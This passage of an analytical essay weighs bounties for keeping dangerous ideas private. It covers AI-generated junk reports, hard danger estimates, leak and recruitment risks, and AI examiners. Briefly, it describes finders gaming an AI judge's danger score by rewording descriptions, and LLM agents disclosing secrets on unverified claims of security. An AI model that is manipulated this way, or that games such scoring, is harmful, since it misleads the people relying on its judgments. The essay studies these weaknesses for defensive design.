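Suppose again that 30 of 100 finders would publish without a bounty and 70 would keep quiet. If the bounty persuades half of the 30 to stay silent, it keeps 15 more ideas private. That benefit disappears if 15 of the other 70, or about one in five, change their minds and publish. The s′ of 0.2 in the first example could be the net result of 15 would-be publishers staying silent and five conscientious finders publishing.

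Nobody has tested this on people with dangerous ideas. Some software projects have recently stopped paying for reports but still ask for them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, lost its bounty funding in 2026. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* asks researchers to keep reporting flaws without payment. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, also suspended payments, but Heise's *Due to AI* notes that it still credits people for valid reports when it publishes them. Public credit may keep people reporting after payments stop. A bounty office can't offer that, because publicly thanking someone for a dangerous idea would reveal whom to ask about it.

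### Reports that take a minute to write

The Cambridge researcher expected the existential-risk bounty to attract cranks, because the centre already received many books of biblical predictions by post. AI systems have since made it much easier to produce submissions that look serious.

The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to describe real flaws. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, while the number of reports doubled. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

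Turso, a database company that also closed its bounty, complained that a junk report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry*. If each report takes two hours to read, finding one real flaw takes about 13 hours when 15% of reports are genuine and 40 hours when 5% are.

It isn't clear how much of curl's problem the money caused, because the project dropped its rewards at the same time as it moved its reporting from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, to GitHub. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that the change of provider had "an immense impact" on the number of reports. The project went back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). The number of reports later rose sharply again, but Stenberg found them much better than before.

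Ending the rewards didn't stop the flood of reports. It may have discouraged people from sending junk, although better AI models could also explain the improvement. The unpaid reports suggest that several years of bounties hadn't destroyed people's willingness to report flaws without pay. This is only mildly reassuring for a bounty office, because people who report bugs can expect a fix, which they couldn't expect for an idea with no defence.

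Too many genuine reports can also be a problem. On 27 March 2026, HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded program for open-source software. IT Brew mentions the pause alongside programs that closed because of junk reports, but HackerOne (2026) says it paused because AI-assisted research was uncovering more flaws and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. The program had already set aside 20% of its rewards to support fixing flaws.

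A bounty for warnings could run into the same trouble. In the balance formula, b falls when reports arrive faster than anyone can act on them. If an office bought ten times as many warnings without paying for more defensive work, it would mostly be building a longer list of dangerous ideas. It should buy only as many warnings as people have time to work on, and spend a good part of its budget on that work.

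If the office pays on publication, storing junk takes little work because the office doesn't read entries when finders register them. But it later has to pay for guesses that happen to match what is published. An AI system could write the speculator's 500 guesses in minutes. If it wrote 50,000 and only one in a thousand came true, the speculator would collect 50 bounties, worth $2.5 million at $50,000 each. If the office pays early instead, it must read every submission first, and few people are both expert enough to judge dangerous ideas and trustworthy enough to see them.

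Bug bounty programs are trying several remedies. Firedancer, a project that makes software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, requires researchers to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for every report they want considered for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). HackerOne now checks researchers' identities before they can submit reports. A bounty office could copy either measure, but it would lose finders who can't pay the fee or who want to stay anonymous.

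In *Raising the bar*, GitHub, which hosts software projects, complained of a sharp increase in reports that show no real security impact. In July 2026 it cut public rewards by at least half at every level of severity. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public program, compared with $20,000–$30,000 or more before, while invited researchers can earn at least $30,000.

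Inviting people with a good record makes sense for bug bounties, because an experienced researcher may have found dozens of bugs. It would work badly for dangerous ideas, because most people who find one by accident will do so only once, so they will have no record. Anyone with a long record is probably the kind of hunter the office wants to discourage.

A bounty office would do better to pay less for easy finds. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that routine bugs of medium severity will probably earn less as AI makes them cheaper to find. She doesn't expect bounties to disappear, and says payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. An office that buys silence has even more reason to pay less for easy finds. If a widely available AI system will produce an idea for anyone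 who asks, a bounty on that idea would encourage more people to ask.

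## Can anyone estimate how dangerous an idea is?

A bounty that pays more for more dangerous ideas needs an estimate of the danger, d, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. In Bad IDEA's formula, the main part of the payment is proportional to d, so doubling the estimate doubles that part. The office can measure the delay and count the finders who come forward, but it has to guess d. The finder usually knows more about the idea than the examiner does, and earns more if the guess is too high. If everyone keeps the idea secret, it does no harm, so nobody can check later whether it would have done $1 million or $1 billion of damage.

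Engineers at a software company can check how serious a reported flaw is by trying it on a copy of the program and seeing what an attacker would gain. Testing a dangerous idea is riskier because it could mean building what the office is paying to prevent.

### Multiplying guesses

In *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*, Niplav and a co-author admit that danger is hard to estimate. They suggest a rough estimate that combines how many people could use the idea to do harm with how damaging that would be. Simply multiplying the two would overstate the danger, because most people who could do harm don't want to, and most who want to would fail.

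Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model biological risk as a chain of steps from someone's intention to an actual event. The person can fail at any step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies this model to an imaginary idea. Two examiners agree on everything except two steps, where the second examiner's figures are ten times as high.

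| | First examiner | Second examiner |
|---|---|---|
| People who could use the idea | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who would try | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of getting the equipment | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of making it work | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of using it successfully | 50% | 50% |
| Expected number of successful attacks | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Damage per attack | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Danger (d) | $10 million | $1 billion |

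If the office pays 0.1% of d for each year of silence, the first examiner would award $10,000 a year and the second $1 million, even though neither estimate of d is absurd.

The calculation multiplies six guesses. If each is typically off by a factor of three in a random direction, some errors cancel, but the product is still typically off by a factor of about 15. An examiner who is three times too pessimistic about all six gets a figure 729 times too high.

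A finder can also raise d without lying. In this example, someone who worked out an easier way to get the equipment might raise that chance from 5% to 50%, which would increase the payment tenfold. A payment proportional to danger therefore rewards people for making their ideas more dangerous before they register them.

### How many steps are left

Sandberg and Nelson also account for there being many weak attackers and a few powerful ones, who are more likely to get past each step. The powerful attackers are the main threat when a project has many steps, but the weak ones become the main threat as the number of steps falls.

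The table shows a simplified version with 10,000 weak attackers, each with a 10% chance of passing any given step, and ten strong ones, each with a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak attackers | Expected successes, strong attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 108.1 |

An idea that removes one step out of six adds about 0.7 successful attacks. An idea that removes one step out of three adds about 91, or 130 times as many. So an examiner who understands an idea perfectly can still get d badly wrong by miscounting the steps around it. The correct value of d also changes over time. An idea that was nearly harmless when the finder registered it may become dangerous ten years later because somebody else has published a way around another step.

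The steps needn't be equally difficult, and in Sandberg and Nelson's model the hardest one sets the limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, claims that one late step in developing a catastrophic biological agent is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. If so, only well-resourced groups that set out to do harm could succeed, and an idea that made any other step easier would barely add to the danger. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* instead attributes most of the risk to numerous, poorly resourced people, and suggests that AI could make biological weapons much more accessible to them. For the same idea, an examiner's choice between these two views could easily change d by a factor of a thousand.

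Written descriptions probably lead examiners to overestimate how dangerous an idea is. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* argues that discussions of biosecurity stress the consequences of misuse and neglect its likelihood. Technology also depends on skills that nobody has written down. Even virologists who know the methods behind one well-known virus synthesis find it very hard and slow to repeat. A finder's description would include the frightening part of an idea but omit most of the practical difficulty.

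### A screen without a price

Aird's screen replaces the multiplication with two questions. The first is whether the information is potent, which depends on how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. The second is whether it is counterfactually rare, which depends on how much specialised knowledge it takes to work out, how counterintuitive it is and what reason others have to look for it. A bounty is worth considering only when the answer to both is yes. For example, the fact that nuclear weapons are possible is potent but widely known, so it makes more sense to control uranium than to pay people to keep quiet.

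An examiner can probably answer these questions more reliably than they can choose between $10 million and $1 billion, so the screen would be a good first test for early payments. However, it doesn't set a price, and rarity depends on which attackers the office is worried about.

According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a potential bioterrorist does. Publishing an idea that is easy to find does little extra harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but it can be risky if they are numerous and unsophisticated. Rediscovery rates for software flaws measure how often skilled people find the same flaw, but an idea that is common knowledge among specialists could still be new to everyone who would misuse it.

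### Two estimates of the same experiments

A dispute about flu research shows how widely experts can disagree. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu and some related threats more severe or more transmissible in mammals. The argument that followed was mainly about laboratory accidents, so the comparison with dangerous ideas is imperfect. Accident risk should also have been easier to estimate than the price of a private idea, because laboratories keep some records of accidents.

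In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did such research. They took the rate of accidental infections at American high-containment laboratories, which was four in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

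Lipsitch and Inglesby first put the minimum death toll at 2 million, which was ten times too low. Their *Erratum* (2015) corrected the range to between 20 million and 1.6 billion deaths, or an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million for each laboratory-year. Even within their own estimate, the highest expected toll per laboratory-year is 800 times the lowest.

Ron Fouchier, who runs experiments of this kind at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, disagreed. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he calculated that infections in his laboratory of ten workers would spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years, and noted that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

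The two estimates differ by a factor of 30 to 40 million. An office that set bounties in proportion to them would offer $1 million using Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures and about three cents using Fouchier's.

Both sides showed their calculations, so readers can see where the gap comes from. The last column of the table gives the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

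| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and the right measure is infections per authorised person | 14 | A record of zero doesn't mean zero risk, and many authorised people spend little time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs make his laboratory safer | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
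| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record already includes many treated workers |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | The factor is probably 5 to 8, if anyone notices the infection |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | Nobody has data for this, and somebody has to notice first |
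| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Fouchier's side had earlier presented such work as evidence about people |

The largest reductions come from assumptions about how well precautions work. Fouchier concedes that nobody knows the size of the improvement from better equipment and training, but he assumes it is at least tenfold. He also assumes that an infected worker in quarantine would meet one person instead of about a hundred.

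Multiplying these factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently. If one infection in twenty goes unnoticed, quarantine reduces contacts by a factor of 17 instead of 100, and the drugs fail in the same cases. The reply is convincing on this point, and Fouchier's figure is probably far too low.

Lipsitch and Inglesby list several reasons their figure may be too high for a careful laboratory. One is that most such work takes place under better containment than their data reflect. Another is that a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe and colleagues, 2015) addressed this link between ferret and human transmission. Both sides had been relying on assumptions about it, and nobody had measured it.

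The accident records don't settle the matter either. By a standard rule of thumb, if no viral infections were seen in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier was disputing. The estimate depends just as much on which data are used. Fouchier started from a rate below one infection per 70,000 authorised people a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer records from one American institute, which show about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, a rate about 700 times as high.

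A bounty office would have no such records for an unpublished idea. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors to calculate the risk that someone would deliberately misuse published results, but gave no number for it.

### The finder writes the description

Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that Fouchier had first described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Later, when the question was whether the work should continue, he argued that the virus would probably spread poorly among people. His account of the virus itself seems to have changed, which the safety of his laboratory would not explain.

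The American government's biosecurity advisers had to judge the work from the researchers' account of it. They first advised against publishing the studies in full, but reversed that advice after seeing more complete manuscripts. One adviser, Michael Imperiale, said the original paper had led them to believe the airborne virus was lethal to ferrets, and that he had not realised it spread less easily than seasonal flu.

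Unlike Fouchier, a finder under Bad IDEA would be paid more for a more dangerous idea, and so would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger from the start. The finder would also be writing for a few examiners who couldn't ask the wider field for a second opinion.

### Paying for the largest errors

Even if every finder is honest, an office that pays most for the ideas it rates most dangerous will mostly be paying for its own overestimates. Suppose it receives 100 equally dangerous ideas, and its estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. Some ideas will look trivial and others catastrophic by chance. The table shows how much the office would typically overrate the idea it ranks highest.

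| Ideas judged | Estimates typically off by a factor of 3 | Estimates typically off by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 times too high | 35 times too high |
| 100 | 16 times too high | 320 times too high |
| 1,000 | 35 times too high | 1,700 times too high |

The office pays the most where it most overestimates the danger. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the holder who most underestimates an idea's danger publishes it. People who overrate their own ideas are also more likely to submit them, which adds to the effect before any examiner is involved.

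The office can correct for this by moving every estimate towards the average. If real dangers vary about as much as the examiners' errors do, an idea that looks 100 times as dangerous as a typical one has about an even chance of being less than ten times as dangerous, so the office should treat it as ten times as dangerous. But to know how far to move the estimates, the office would need to know how much real dangers vary, and it would have only its own estimates to learn that from.

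### Panels

Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that people without a personal stake should direct risk assessments, as in peer review. That removes one source of bias, and averaging several estimates reduces random error. If five examiners are each typically off by a factor of ten, and their errors are unrelated, the geometric mean of their estimates is typically off by a factor of 2.8. If shared assumptions account for half the variance in their errors, the factor is about 6.

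Averaging works badly when experts disagree about the model. In the flu dispute, the two camps' higher estimates are 1 in 1,000 a year and 3 in 100 billion a year. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, while the square root of their product is about 1 in 6 million. The choice of average changes the answer by a factor of about 2,900, and neither camp would accept either result. A panel would do better to record an estimate for each step, so its members can at least see which step they disagree about.

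The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria shows how a larger group can assess a danger. These bacteria, which nobody has made, would consist of mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group included immunologists, ecologists, biosecurity specialists and researchers who had hoped to create mirror life themselves. It explained its reasoning in a long technical report.

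The group published the warning even though doing so would draw attention to the idea. It judged that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would take a major effort to build. It wanted researchers, funders and governments to discuss limits before then. Scientists discussed the question again at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025.

Some of these assessors were arguing against their own research plans, so their alarm is more credible than that of a finder who is paid more for sounding alarmed. They also only had to decide whether the danger was serious enough to justify stopping. A bounty office that pays in proportion to d would have to estimate d as a number, with far fewer people involved.

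### Tiers and caps

An office could sort ideas into a few broad tiers instead. For example, it could pay $20,000 if d is between $1 million and $100 million, $60,000 if it is between $100 million and $10 billion, and $180,000 above that. The two examiners who put the same idea at $10 million and $1 billion would then award $20,000 and $60,000, so their payments would differ by a factor of three even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

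Tiers also weaken the reward for exaggeration, except near a boundary. A finder whose idea appears to pose $90 million of danger can gain $40,000 by making it sound slightly worse. The top payment caps what the office can lose on any one mistake. This cap would turn away few finders who only need compensation for a lost publication, but it wouldn't win over someone with a buyer willing to pay more.

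Officials may find it easier to raise a danger rating than to lower it. The United States keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, with stricter rules for those in Tier 1. Wells, Grisham and Parker note that the government has published general criteria for adding agents to the list and for placing them in Tier 1, but no clear steps for moving them down or removing them. A bounty examiner would face similar pressure to rate ideas too high, because underrating an idea that later leads to deaths would hurt the examiner's career much more than overpaying for one that doesn't.

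### Judging the idea after it is public

If the office pays on publication, its examiners can consult as many specialists as they like, since the idea is no longer secret. They can also look at what has happened since, but a few years without a disaster are only weak evidence that an idea is safe. If an idea has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is a 90% chance that nothing will have happened after five years. If the office paid according to the harm it had observed by then, payment would depend on chance, and nine out of ten people who found such ideas would get nothing.

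The flu experiments have the same problem. Fouchier cites a decade of transmission studies without a recorded infection. But even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 82% chance of seeing no infections.

Defences make the record even harder to interpret. If publishing an idea prompts governments to prepare, and the preparation works, the idea will look harmless. The office should therefore use observed harm as one piece of evidence and keep the tiers.

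### AI judges

Niplav and the co-author mention AI systems trained to estimate how bad an idea is. An AI judge could apply one standard to thousands of entries, and the office might be able to erase the judge after it had read them. No published test appears to show that an AI system can accurately quantify the danger of an unpublished idea, and it is hard to see how anyone would score such a test. Developers could train a system to match expert ratings, but it would also learn the experts' shared mistakes.

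Sorting submissions is a more realistic job for an AI judge. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 submissions are seriously dangerous, and that the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would pass 108 submissions to the human examiners, nine of them dangerous. The examiners would have about a ninth as much to read, but the judge would miss one dangerous idea. Only one in twelve flagged submissions would deserve a bounty, so a flag alone shouldn't trigger a payment.

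If an AI judge estimates the danger, finders can also practise raising its estimate. If rewording a description typically changes the estimate by a factor of three, a finder who tries 100 wordings on a similar public model and submits the highest-scoring one could raise the estimate about sixteenfold. The office could keep its own model private and accept only one description per idea, but finders would still learn which phrases raise such models' estimates. Fixed payments for each tier would give them much less to gain from knowing this.

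## What if the stored ideas, or the people who reported them, reach the wrong hands?

A bounty office has to gather private ideas in one place and let people read them in order to rate them. *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*, by Niplav and a co-author, lists "Repository for malign actors to go & recruit" among the drawbacks of its scheme. This covers two dangers, since a thief might steal the ideas, or a recruiter might use the office's records to find people who can think of such ideas and offer them money for more. Deleting the descriptions of the ideas makes theft harder but doesn't prevent recruitment, because a recruiter needs only the names of the people who reported them.

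### What remains after the office deletes a description

The finder and the examiners who read a description still remember it after the office deletes the file. The office also has to keep some record of whom it paid, when and how much, if only for its auditors. The table compares what a thief or recruiter could get under the two ways of paying.

| What remains | Payment on publication | Early payment |
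|---|---|---|
| Examiners' memories | Ideas that are already public | Ideas that are still private |
| Payment records | Who foresaw a danger that everyone now knows about | Who has a dangerous idea that is still private |
| Submission times | When somebody had an idea nobody at the office has read | When somebody had an idea the office found dangerous |
| The finder | Knows the idea and must keep the full description | Knows the idea but can destroy the description |

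Payment records can reveal how dangerous an idea is, as well as the names of the people who were paid. In Bad IDEA's formula, the payment to a sole finder is roughly the danger multiplied by the delay. Anyone who learns that the office paid 100,020 units for a ten-year-old entry can work out that its danger was about 10,000. Broad payment tiers would hide more, but a thief could still pick out the people in the top tier.

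Submission times can help an attacker guess an idea's subject. If a chemist registers an idea three days after a conference, the attacker could start with the topics in the conference programme.

Payment on publication is safer in almost every row. The exception is the finder's own copy of the description, which may stay on a home computer for forty years with little or no security.

With early payment, an impostor could also set up a fake bounty office, promise generous payments and collect the descriptions. If the fake office promised payment on publication instead, it would receive only hashes.

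### Recruiting the finders

Suppose one researcher in 1,000 could come up with a seriously dangerous idea, and each person a recruiter approaches has a 10% chance of reporting the approach. A recruiter who approaches researchers at random needs about 1,000 attempts to find one capable person, and somebody will almost certainly report the recruiter first. If half the people on the office's payment list are capable, a recruiter who has the list needs about two attempts, with a 19% chance that somebody reports them.

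People capable of helping a malicious actor may still refuse. Finders who went to a bounty office instead of a buyer have shown some conscience. But they also responded to an offer of money, and those who must wait decades to be paid, until their idea is published, may be short of money.

Some protections against cheating, such as caps on entries, depend on checking identities. These checks produce a list of people who have reported dangerous ideas, which makes it easier for someone to recruit them.

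The office could have one organisation check identities and send payments without seeing any ideas, and another judge the ideas under random reference numbers. If a thief has a 5% chance of breaking into each organisation in a given year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of getting into both is 0.25%. The separation would be imperfect, because a specialist can sometimes recognise a colleague's idea from the way it is written.

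### How the risk grows with the number of readers

If each of k readers independently leaks an idea with probability q in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^k

This has the same form as the formula for the unilateralist's curse, since one person is enough in both cases.

| Readers | One year, q = 0.1% | Ten years, q = 0.1% | One year, q = 1% | Ten years, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
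| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 99.3% |

Former employees can still leak what they read. Suppose the office keeps a description on file for five examiners at a time and replaces all five every five years. Twenty people will have read it within twenty years. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it every year after first reading it, including after leaving the job, the chance of a leak over that period is 92%. If only two examiners read it once and the office then deletes it, the chance is 33%. Deletion is therefore worth doing even though the examiners may remember what they read.

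Dividing the reading among examiners also reduces how many ideas leak. Suppose 20 examiners handle 100 ideas, each examiner has a 1% yearly chance of leaking, and anyone who leaks gives away everything they have read. If all of them read every idea, the office loses about 18 ideas a year on average. If only two examiners read each idea, it loses about two. But the office would then find it harder to notice when two finders register the same idea in different words, and to keep its danger ratings consistent.

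The risk that examiners leak the idea also reduces the bounty's benefit. Suppose payment lowers the finder's chance of leaking from 3% a year to 1%. Four examiners who each have a 0.5% chance of leaking would cancel out that gain. A panel of five would give a steadier estimate of the danger, but the idea would be more likely to leak than if the office had never heard of it.

### Two collections of software exploits

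No bounty office exists to supply a value for q. The closest cases come from organisations that keep software exploits for governments.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools that came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool, released in April 2017, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread to about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. The NotPetya attack used it too in June. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

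The NSA has far more money and security staff than a bounty office could expect. The damage also happened after a fix was available, which would not be true of an idea with no defence.

The other case involved a trusted insider, Peter Williams. He led Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and zero-days, according to The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*. He used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components from about 2022 to 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

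In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million, and a prosecutor said the manager had sold the material for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury also sanctioned the brokerage.

The price was therefore at most about a ninth of the loss. A buyer has to offer only enough to tempt the insider, which can be far less than the secret is worth. So a bounty office can't assume its most dangerous ideas will be the most expensive to steal.

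Williams's contracts also included regular payments for "follow-on support" after the initial sale, so the broker was paying for his help as well as the files. The finder of a dangerous idea could provide the same sort of help, and might understand the idea better than any examiner who had read about it.

The two cases show that rules, secure networks and the threat of prison don't reduce q to zero. They don't show how often secrets leak, because collections that stay secret don't make the news.

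### Examiners that can forget

Niplav and the co-author suggest three ways to deal with examiners' memories of the ideas, but call them unrealistic. Examiners could take drugs that erase the memory, or the office could use AI systems to estimate how bad an idea is. The office could also use "em spurs", short-lived copies of emulated human minds, which don't exist.

Researchers have since studied AI examiners, mainly as an answer to Arrow's information paradox. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers. A language model acting for the buyer reads the passages on offer and selects which to buy. The market then erases the rejected passages from the model's memory.

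GPT-4 bought only the best passage about 17% more often when it could read the passages instead of just the titles. The model Llama 2 also produced better answers for the same money when it could inspect what it was buying, especially with larger budgets. But Rahaman and colleagues assume that the market controls the buyers and enforces the forgetting, so their experiments don't test whether a dishonest operator could keep a copy.

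*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware to enforce confidentiality. An inventor's AI agent and an investor's AI agent negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that is meant to hide what happens inside even from the machine's owner. If they agree, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes everything.

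An office that is buying only silence has no use for the idea, so its program should delete the description whether or not the finder gets paid, and output only a payment tier. If the office is buying a warning, the program would have to release the text to somebody who could build a defence, and that person would remember the idea even if the program deleted its copy.

The paper also works out when a secret becomes too valuable for the hardware to protect. Suppose m hardware companies each hold a share of the secret and can read it only by colluding. They would split its value equally. Each has a chance u of escaping detection, and if anyone detects the breach, each company pays a penalty C. Collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

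m·C·(1 − u^m)/u^m

If each company has an 80% chance of escaping detection and the penalty is $10 million, the limit is about $29 million with three companies and about $103 million with five. This calculation assumes that the thieves want money and fear the penalty, so it is of little use against someone who wants to carry out the idea, or a government that controls the companies.

Physical attacks are another weakness. In October 2025 researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from fully updated machines, as The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes major vulnerabilities in the same kind of hardware. Someone with physical access to the computer is best placed to attempt such an attack, so if an office keeps the machine in its own building, finders still have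 to trust its staff.

The finder can also reveal the idea to the wrong person. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how AI agents built on ten language models judge whether it is safe to talk. Each agent represented an inventor and answered a question from a possible investor. A separate model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed the whole invention). The table shows the average scores over 2,000 runs.

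| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.30 |
| They are secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| They are secure, and a check confirms it | 0.47 |
| They are secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

The models revealed almost as much after an unsupported claim of security as after a successful check. All ten revealed less when the check failed. When it succeeded, seven revealed more than they had on the claim alone, and three revealed less. None of the agents was really in a secure environment, so a fake bounty office that made the same claim would presumably have learned just as much.

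A finder might try to avoid revealing the idea at all by using cryptographic methods that prove something has a certain property without showing the thing itself. But Stephenson and colleagues warn that a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. An examiner would have to know which properties to ask about, and danger isn't a single property that a program can check.

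Even a perfect examiner's decision reveals some information. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Manhattan Project, just announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. Similarly, anyone who sees a top-tier payment to a known specialist can infer that there is something worth finding in that person's field. So examiners that forget the ideas they assess reduce the risk of theft but do little to prevent someone from recruiting the people who report them.

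### A list that hardly anyone can read

Biosecurity already has a working system that checks for dangers without showing its danger list to most of the people involved. Companies that make custom DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but if the screening list were public, anyone could use it to learn which sequences are dangerous. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with the list while both are in coded form.

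Ordinary hashes hide short DNA sequences no better than they hide short descriptions, so SecureDNA also uses a secret key to compute its codes. The system splits the key among several servers, and a minimum number of them must work together to compute each code. The system hides both the customer's order and the hazards from the servers, which limit how many codes anyone can request.

If three of five servers must cooperate and each has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the attacker has about a 0.12% chance of controlling enough of them. This assumes the break-ins are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five servers ran the same faulty software.

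A bounty office could protect its register of hashes the same way. If the servers allowed 1,000 requests a day, testing a billion possible one-sentence entries would take about 2,700 years instead of a second.

Somebody may still know the original list, although Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" does and that scientists could add new threats without revealing them to the servers. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examines a system in which a curator fills the list and can read it.

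Sherman and colleagues also found that an attacker could get around the limit on requests if a DNA company connected to a corrupted server. A later version of the software fixed the weakness. When told about it, SecureDNA's developers replied that keeping the list secret wasn't very important, partly because most known hazards are already described in public documents. Secrecy matters more for the relatively few newly discovered ones. A bounty office would mostly hold ideas that are not yet public, so it couldn't treat such a weakness as minor.

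The method suits data hazards better than idea hazards. A computer can compare two DNA sequences letter by letter, but it can't match the codes for one idea worded two different ways. A match in SecureDNA also stops a company from making the DNA, so somebody who found a dangerous sequence could protect people by adding it to the list, without publishing it. Most dangerous ideas don't pass through a similar checkpoint.

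### Choosing who may read

When defenders need the details, an office can share them only with people it has vetted. *The Paraphrase Project* presents a 2025 *Science* paper on using AI to redesign proteins so that screening software might miss them. The paper showed that updated software could catch them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) manages tiered access to the paper's sensitive material.

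Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used IBBIS again for a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They published their methods and main results but withheld the supplementary data as "a potential information hazard", which researchers can ask IBBIS to access. This works for data hazards, but with an idea hazard, the main result is the dangerous part.

Similar proposals cover AI tools for biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends setting access tiers by each tool's risk and balancing security with fair access. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own researchers. That would help an office choose readers but would be awkward for a finder who has no institution.

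Vetting lowers q, but adding readers can undo the benefit. Two hundred vetted people who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year are about as risky as 20 people at 1%. Requiring an employer's recommendation also wouldn't have stopped Williams, whose employer had put him in charge of a division.

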